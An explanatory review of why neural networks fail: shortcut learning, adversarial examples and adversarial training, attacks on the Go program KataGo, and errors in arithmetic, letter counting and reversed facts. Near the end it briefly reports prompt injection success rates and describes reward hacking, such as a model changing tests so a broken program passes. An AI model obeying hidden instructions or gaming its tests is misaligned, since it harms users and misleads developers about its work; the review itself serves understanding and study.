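Sometimes the shortcut is also the better predictor in the training data. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers colored the digits so that color matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. After ordinary training, the network scored 23.7% on the test. A penalty on large outputs raised the score to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on gray images. The penalized network still used color, but with so little confidence that shape could outweigh it. The researchers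 chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, which developers usually cannot do.

More data of the usual kind can even make the problem worse. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020), researchers started with a balanced dataset and added copies of the examples in which the misleading feature matched the label. The copies contained no new information, but the trained network relied more on that feature.

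### Retraining the last layer and balancing groups

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the intended feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell land birds from water birds. The background matched the type of bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. When the test pictures were grouped by bird and background, accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 73.8%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain gray raised worst-group accuracy to 93.7% without retraining. The network could recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

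Kirichenko and colleagues qualified Shah's result by repeating the test with the digits and photographs. They found that networks learned to recognize the photographs well if the digit matched the class in 99% of the training images instead of all of them. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, but it may still not rely on that feature.

Their remedy retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. In the cow and camel example, balance helps because when half the photographs are exceptions, the pushes on the background weight cancel out from the start, so it stays at zero while the animal weight grows.

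The table compares this remedy with training the whole network on a balanced subset, and with Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The tasks are recognizing birds, recognizing blond hair (where the shortcut is gender), deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (where it is negation words), and detecting toxic comments (where it is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims). The figures are accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets where Kirichenko and colleagues report it.

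| Task | Ordinary training | Balanced subset | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9 (98.1) | 89.1 | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| Blond hair | 46.9 (95.3) | 85.6 | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9 (82.8) | 68.9 | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| Toxic comments | 55.6 (92.1) | – | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

All three methods raised accuracy on the worst group, but average accuracy fell in every case where a figure is available. Blond men, the worst group in the hair task, make up about 1% of the training pictures. Raising accuracy on them by 41 percentage points adds only 0.4 points to the average, while the network loses a cue that helped with many other pictures. A developer who chose between versions by average accuracy would keep the one that uses the shortcut.

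Balancing can also waste data. The smallest group of birds has 56 pictures, so a balanced subset contains only 224 of the 4,795.

Retraining the last layer has limits too. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified it by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. But training the whole network also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.0% to 60.3%.

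### Finding shortcuts that nobody has listed

Developers can balance groups only if they know what the shortcut is. Even then, deleting the feature may not be enough. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon tool for rating job applicants that had learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing the applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

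Some methods find the exceptions automatically. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first trained a small network that relied heavily on shortcuts and treated the examples it got wrong as exceptions. While training a larger network, they mixed its internal representation of each typical example with that of an exception with the same label. On three language tasks, average accuracy on test sets where common shortcuts fail rose from 50.7% to 67.1%, while accuracy on ordinary test sets fell only from 87.8% to 87.4%. Nine earlier methods scored between 61.0% and 63.2% on the test sets where shortcuts fail. The method also improved a model with about 3 billion weights, though most experiments used BERT, a much smaller model.

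A network does not necessarily use every pattern in its data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests which patterns a network uses. A language model suggests possible shortcuts in a set of texts and writes a small program to detect each one. The system keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label, such as the word "never" in sentence pairs labeled as contradictions. Another language model then edits the texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. If the network's probability for the linked label drops, the network was using the pattern.

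BERT used nine of ten suspected shortcuts in the sentence-pair data, and the related model RoBERTa used six. On a sentiment task, the system found no shortcuts that the network used, and retraining against the suspected patterns did not help. On toxic comments, retraining the last layer with groups based on the detected shortcuts gave 70.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as with groups labeled by people. These networks are several years old, but the system also found suspicious patterns in data of concern in 2026, the preference data used to test reward models, which score chatbot answers.

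### Shortcuts in models that answer questions about images

General-purpose models train on far more varied data than bird classifiers, so it was unclear whether they would have the same problem. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test from shortcuts found in real images. One picture shows a person walking with ski poles, which a model may mistake for skiing.

The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which OpenAI's GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o itself labeled 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a shortcut, and human reviewers agreed on 194. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points higher on the pictures without the feature.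 This left 124 questions, each with a different shortcut.

None of the 15 models tested did better than guessing on the original questions. The table shows the two best models and three from OpenAI, with all figures in percent.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the misleading feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
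| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion weights) | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o had already got every original question wrong, so the scores on these questions do not measure how often models fail because of shortcuts. GPT-4o failed about 85% of them again, and the other models' low scores suggest that they share many of its errors.

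The generated pictures are a fairer test, especially for o3 and o4-mini, because the researchers did not use those two models to select the questions. Both models still scored more than 30 points lower on them than on ordinary questions, although some of that gap may come from other differences between generated and real pictures.

o3 and o4-mini were the newest models in the study, so its scores do not describe the models of late 2026. Agents built on 2026 models may have a similar problem, since those in LongPuzzleBench relied on visible progress even where it was misleading, but that study did not trace the habit to patterns in the training data.

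### Whether a correction spreads to other shortcuts

Yang and colleagues also tested whether training against some shortcuts helps with others. They trained two models on 70% of the shortcuts, used 10% to adjust the training, and tested on the remaining 20%. The table shows percent accuracy on the original questions for those unseen shortcuts and on ordinary questions.

| Training material | Qwen, unseen shortcuts | Qwen, ordinary | Llama, unseen shortcuts | Llama, ordinary |
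|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 35.2 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 73.4 |
| Original questions | 45.6 | 81.4 | 59.2 | 66.5 |
| Generated pictures | 78.4 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 56.8 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8 | 74.5 | 71.2 | 64.7 |

Training with the generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on original questions involving unseen shortcuts. Only about 25 such questions were left for this test, but Qwen also improved on the roughly 250 generated pictures of unseen shortcuts, from 41.9% to 75.6%. A correction can therefore spread well beyond the cases used in training, at least when those cases are varied.

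The models scored 14 percentage points lower on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues think the models learned to attend more to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid whichever answer the most striking feature suggested, since that answer was wrong in all the generated training pictures. This rule would work on new shortcuts but fail on ordinary questions, where the striking feature usually points to the right answer. The drop was smaller after mixed training, which fits this explanation but does not rule out the first.

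*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) raises a similar doubt about language models. It notes that another study, which found dramatic gains from training on artificial cause-and-effect problems, did not investigate whether the models had learned to reason or had found a shortcut.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading images are. Qwen gained 43.2 points on unseen shortcuts and lost 14.0 on ordinary questions, so its overall accuracy would rise only if such shortcuts affected more than about 24% of questions. In the collection that Yang and colleagues started from, human reviewers attributed only 194 of GPT-4o's errors to shortcuts, or 0.35% of all questions. The true share may be higher, but a developer using those questions to choose between the two versions of Qwen would almost certainly keep the one that relies more on shortcuts.

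## Why small changes to an input still fool networks

A network can also fail on an ordinary photograph with nothing misleading in the background. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network misjudge it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade and can now train networks that resist many such changes, but people still resist them far better.

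### What counts as a small change

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. Each number ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Researchers usually allow each number to change by at most 8/255.

Let x be the photograph, c its correct class, δ the list of 3,072 changes and ε the limit of 8/255. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

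most probable class for (x + δ) ≠ c, and |each entry of δ| ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and under every allowed change δ.

Nobody can check every variation, so researchers run strong attack programs and count the photographs on which all of them fail. They usually use AutoAttack, a set of four attack methods. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. One ordinary network in their study classified 94.78% of unaltered photographs correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

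### Many small effects that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest explanation. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker raises every input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the score in the same direction, by a total of

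ε × average weight size × number of inputs = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

A dog with a score of −0.5 becomes a cat with a score of 0.46, although each input contributed only about 0.0003 on average.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01, random changes would typically move the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attacker's change moves it about 55 times as far, so a model can cope well with ordinary noise and still be easy to fool on purpose.

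Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that developers design them to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. To test the idea, they calculated how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value, much as training does for each weight. They then moved every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the loss. This made one network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were large, up to a quarter of the brightness range, but people could still read the digits. The result supports their argument because a single step like this should often fail on a network that is far from linear.

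*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports this explanation by proving that a single step of this kind also fools fully connected networks with random weights, so the weakness can arise without a fault in training.

There is also evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version lie on different pieces, and that the network bends more in the attack's direction than in a random one. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks work better when they take several small steps and recalculate the direction each time, which would make no difference in a linear model. These findings rule out the strict version of the explanation, but a network could bend many times and still respond fairly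 steadily overall, enough for many small effects to add up.

### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that small changes fool networks because networks rely on real but faint patterns in photographs that predict the class but mean nothing to people. In their account, networks learn these patterns because training rewards accuracy, and an attacker can reverse the patterns with a small change.

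Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature f is any number calculated from the image, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The definitions are

useful: average of y × f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of the lowest y × f(x + δ) that any allowed change can produce > 0

A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is called non-robust. For example, a fine texture might average 0.3 on the first measure. If an allowed change can shift it by 0.5 in either direction, its worst-case average is −0.2, so an attack can make it point toward the wrong class on average.

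To test whether networks use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave that class, and then labeled it with that class. To a person, the labels looked wrong, with dogs labeled as cats or trucks. But a new network trained only on these altered photographs and their labels classified unaltered photographs well. Only the small alterations connected the photographs to their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in normal photographs.

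In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training photographs to keep only the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good accuracy even on images slightly altered to fool it.

This also explains why an altered image often fools several networks of different designs. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern affects all of them. Unlike a shortcut, such a pattern may hold in general and fail only when someone tampers with it.

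Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes. They cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without using these patterns, and a network trained on those examples does not learn to classify normal images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether non-robust features are useful more broadly, since the experiments extracted them from networks trained on labels. The relabeling experiment is strong evidence that invisible patterns are one cause, but it does not show how much of the problem they explain.

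### Several features in the same neurons

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature and letting these combinations partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because only a few features are usually active at once, so they interfere with each other only slightly.

An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose the feature for whiskers overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each. An attack that activates each of those 50 by 0.2 raises the whiskers feature by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, which could be as much as real whiskers would raise it.

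Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making each feature rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to fool. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. This is good evidence of a causal link in both directions, at least in small networks.

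In ResNet18, an image classifier, researchers could test only whether making the network harder to fool also reduced superposition. They had no direct measure of superposition, so they trained a second network to reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a limited number of features. The reconstruction was more accurate for versions of ResNet18 that resisted attacks, which suggests that those versions used less superposition. Images altered by multi-step attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as unaltered images did. The researchers could not test whether reducing superposition makes a real network harder to fool, because nobody knew how to reduce it directly.

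*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with small networks and vision transformers. It found that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but did not find that superposition is necessary for vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

### The region a network calls "cat"

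Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to one class, such as "cat", with a probability above 90%. To sample this region, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

(sum of the variances)² ÷ sum of the squared variances

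The variances are measured along the main directions in which the samples differ. If the samples vary equally in two directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is (1 + 1)² ÷ (1 + 1) = 2.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region for a class had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class had about 10. A second measure, based on the distances between neighboring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real photographs. Samples from the network's "cat" region look like noise to a person. The same was true of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Its region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

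A region that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every image, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this by simplifying the region to an ellipsoid. The squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

That is a large drop, but it does not explain why tiny changes are enough. If every input value changes by 8/255, the squared length of the change is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, which is far less than 50. The measurements on real networks fit the explanation better, because the squared distance approached zero for the regions with the most dimensions.

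The researchers then compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its regions had. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for real photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional regions, some samples were recognizable as horses or dogs.

This correlation does not prove that high dimension makes networks easy to fool. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so training against attacks might have lowered it as a side effect. The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment to classify noise as a cat, the adjusted samples will still vary in nearly all of those directions, so the fragility will cause the high dimension. The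 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often assign at least 95%. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions and check whether their robust accuracy improves.

Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and several may be true at once. Under any of them, a network that classifies a photograph correctly can misclassify slightly different versions of it, and there are far too many of these to correct one by one.

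### Training a network on its own errors

Adversarial training makes the search for these errors part of training. For each batch of photographs, an attack program looks for the allowed changes that most increase the network's loss. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs, using the original, correct labels. Changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones, so the program searches again for the next batch. In short, training looks for the weights that minimize

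average over all examples of (highest loss that any allowed change can cause)

Goodfellow and colleagues developed the first practical version of adversarial training, in which a network also learns from deliberately altered inputs. It reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong. Training on random noise instead made little difference, as the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. This fits the linear example, in which random changes hardly move the score.

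The same example suggests why robustness can reduce accuracy. If the model used only 30 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, the attacker could move its score by only 8/255 × 3, or about 0.09. But the model would then lose any information about the picture in the other 3,042 inputs.

Adversarial training corrects only the errors that the attack program can find. A limit of 8/255 per pixel value excludes slight rotations of the picture, which can change some values by much more. Even within the limit, the program may miss the worst change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks trained against one-step and multi-step attacks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs with 100 classes. At the three smaller change sizes, their robust accuracy differed by about a percentage point or less. At the largest size, the network trained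 on one-step attacks fell to 0%, while the other kept about 4%. The network trained on one-step attacks had evidently learned to resist only the attack used in its training.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 229 networks and found that adversarial training usually protected against random changes as well, often better than methods designed for that purpose. But the methods designed for random changes had higher accuracy on unaltered inputs and a smaller performance gap between training examples and new ones. A network that resists changes to its training photographs may still be easy to fool with changes to new ones.

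### How robust the best networks are

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs and 75.28% under attack (its robust accuracy). An attacker could therefore change its answer on about one in five of the photographs it normally gets right. The table compares these results with those of two ordinary networks from Salvatore's study. The limit on the attacker's changes is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and all figures are percentages.

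| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one ordinary network | 94.78 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust network | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 robust networks | 87.49 | 53.44 |
| ImageNet, one ordinary network | 76.52 | 0 |
| ImageNet, average of 30 robust networks | 73.12 | 46.69 |

The newest CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

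Adversarial training has improved accuracy on attacked images, where ordinary networks score zero, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 network makes more than twelve times as many errors on unaltered photographs as the best ordinary one. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Developers who expect no attacks therefore have little reason to use adversarial training.

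### Guarantees and their limits

Certified methods prove that no change within a stated limit can alter a network's answer. In the linear example, the score can move by at most 0.96, so a photograph with a score of 1.2 is certain to stay classified as a "cat", but one with a score of 0.5 has no guarantee.

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods. Bound propagation extends the linear calculation to a whole network by working out, layer by layer, the range of values that the allowed changes could produce. It needs special training and takes too much computation for complex networks. Another method limits how quickly the network's output can change. It is faster but works with fewer network designs and often gives smaller guarantees.

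Randomized smoothing works with almost any network. A program adds random noise to many copies of the input, asks the network to classify each one, and returns the most common answer. The guaranteed distance is

r = σ ÷ 2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often the top answer appears, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, r is about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over 3,072 inputs, alters each by only about 1.5/255, much less than 8/255. The guarantee also holds only with high probability because it relies on samples. Every answer requires running the network many times.

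A guarantee means the answer will stay the same, even if it is wrong. As Cullen and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gives the same answer would have a guarantee for every input. An image that someone has already altered can have one too. If a guaranteed answer is wrong, the network will repeat the mistake on every input within the guaranteed distance. The guarantee also covers only the kind of change it specifies, so one for limited changes to pixel values may offer no protection against rotation.

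### Go programs and a losing pattern

The clearest test of whether a corrected weakness returns comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Attacks on KataGo use legal moves instead of small changes to an image, but like image attacks, they look for the inputs on which a network does worst.

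In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. After the researchers added a fixed rule that KataGo could pass only when this could not change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. A newly trained attacker also never won by the passing trick, so the repair held as one in conventional software would.

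The new attacker exploited another weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

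In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games starting from such ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) continued the tests on later versions. The table gives the attackers' results before and after retraining, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
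|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | Original | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, retrained | Original | 32 | 0 of 50 |
| May 2023, retrained | Trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained for longer | Trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, retrained for longer | Trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, retrained for longer | Trained further | 65,536 | 56% |

Retraining KataGo stopped the original attacker, but attackers with more training beat it again, even when it searched much more. They still used rings, with slight differences in the shape or in the stones inside. KataGo had stopped making the exact original mistake, but for a player's purposes it was still making the same kind of mistake, since people find all these rings easy to handle.

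At first, only 0.08% of KataGo's practice games included ring positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried stronger retraining over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker learned to beat the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker. The final version beat the attackers from all earlier rounds but still had the weakness. The last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used for this KataGo, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

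The researchers also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness. An attacker using rings beat it in 78% of games. They suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns mainly from games against itself. Rings rarely appear in these games, and they vary so much in size, shape and surroundings that a program can learn to handle some without learning a rule that covers the rest.

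Broader training might still work. Learning to resist a known attack took little computation, and in the nine-round experiment finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to find attacks, so that a program can train against many more of them. The latest KataGo they tested was from May 2024, and newer versions may be harder to beat.

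## Failures that later models stopped making or make less often

Invented facts, shortcuts and adversarial examples have persisted through years of retraining, but several other well-known failures have become much rarer. Training has removed some of these failures, so models now give the right answer straight away. In other cases, a model would still make the mistake if it had to answer at once, but avoids it by writing out intermediate steps or using a tool such as a calculator.

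### Multi-digit arithmetic

Somani (2024) found that models such as GPT-4o solved only about 60% of a set of arithmetic problems without a calculator. An informal test, *LLM Mental Math*, has models multiply seven pairs of numbers, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers. In an earlier round, described in *are llms any good at mental math*, no model got the nine-digit product right. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all seven products right five times in a row.

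In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave models a harder test in October 2026, with 220 random problems that were either sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits or products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 216 and Gemini 4 Argon solved 207. All three got every product right and failed only on sums of 300-digit or 1,000-digit numbers. Most of Argon's errors came from running out of tokens, while the other two models gave complete but wrong answers that looked just like their correct ones.

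These models reasoned at length before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) shows how much this matters by comparing the same models with as much reasoning as possible and with little or none. The figures are the percentages of answers correct to 15 significant digits.

| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, most reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, most reasoning |
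|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

GPT-5 could multiply almost perfectly, but only if it worked through the problem first.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) examined the addition errors models make when told to write only the answer. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 63% to 92% of these models' errors. In one, the model added the numbers as if one were shifted a few columns. In the other, a "close carry" error, it carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10.

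Models seem to fail on each close carry independently. If the chance of failure is p, a model gets a sum with n close carries right with probability

(1 − p)^n

In random sums, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. A model with a 1% chance of error on each of these columns, and none on the others, would get about 83% of 100-digit sums right but 15% of 1,000-digit sums. A model that seems to have stopped making this mistake may still make it, but too rarely to show up on short sums.

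Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro run code removed most of its errors. The rest occurred when it didn't use the code or copied the result wrongly.

Training alone has removed some simpler errors. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that four models answered 98.5% to 100% of simple additions correctly after pretraining, with no extra training in arithmetic. Multiplication is harder. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that five small models got between 25% and 61% of products of one- to four-digit numbers right when they had to answer immediately.

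*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) found that long reasoning raised Gemini 3's accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0% on problems with unusually long numbers, but used 21 times as many tokens. On problems with numbers of ordinary length, long reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%.

### Counting letters

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that in December 2024, most language models counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. They receive the word as tokens rather than letters. GPT-4o counted correctly if the user first had it list the letters. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview was correct without this step, but took about 22 seconds.

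*CharBench* (2025) tested models on a wider range of tasks involving the letters in words. Models averaged 50.33%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 70.73%. Counting how often a letter appears was the easiest task, while finding a letter's position was much harder.

By November 2025, leading models answered correctly when asked how many r's are in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that slight variations on the question, such as spelling the word with an extra r, could still mislead them. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the models fail. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), small Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing when counting letters, and the Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "1" whatever the word.

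### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that depend on "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. When they gave a model the description of the film's director, it was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

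This happens because models are usually trained to predict the next token. Training on a sentence that starts with the name makes the film more likely to follow the name, but doesn't directly make the name more likely to follow the film. The problem concerns facts stored in the weights, and a model can usually answer in either direction if the sentence is in its context.

Changing the training method can remove much of the reversal curse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Training Llama on the facts with a modified method raised its score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models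 also did far better on reversed questions. They argue that more ordinary text is not enough, because even the whole internet mentions many facts only rarely.

These methods may not teach a model to reverse facts in general. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that a model could answer the reversed question only if training had also made it predict the name. The model seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. If so, correcting one reversed fact would not help it with the next. The result concerns training methods and doesn't show how often the leading chatbots of 2026 still fail on reversed questions.

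### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models usually make fewer errors, but on some tasks they make more, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a contest that offered up to $100,000 for examples. Participants submitted a set of questions and showed how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it.

In one of the tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was a good decision. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happens to win. The bet was still bad, since it loses $89 on average. In the worked examples shown first, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge bets only by their outcomes. Larger models made this mistake more often, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

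*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested even larger models on eleven of the contest's tasks. As models grew, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, and kept falling on four. When the models first saw one correctly worked example, performance did not keep falling on any task. Still, on many of the six tasks, the largest model did no better than the smallest, and even the best model often scored close to chance.

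Another of the tasks tests prompt injection, in which models follow an instruction hidden in text that they should only process. The contest's organizers expected this failure to keep getting worse with size. A different test from December 2026 suggests that size alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the security startup Gray Swan got Google's Gemini 4 Argon to follow hidden instructions within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%.

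### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes. The US standards agency NIST notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it.

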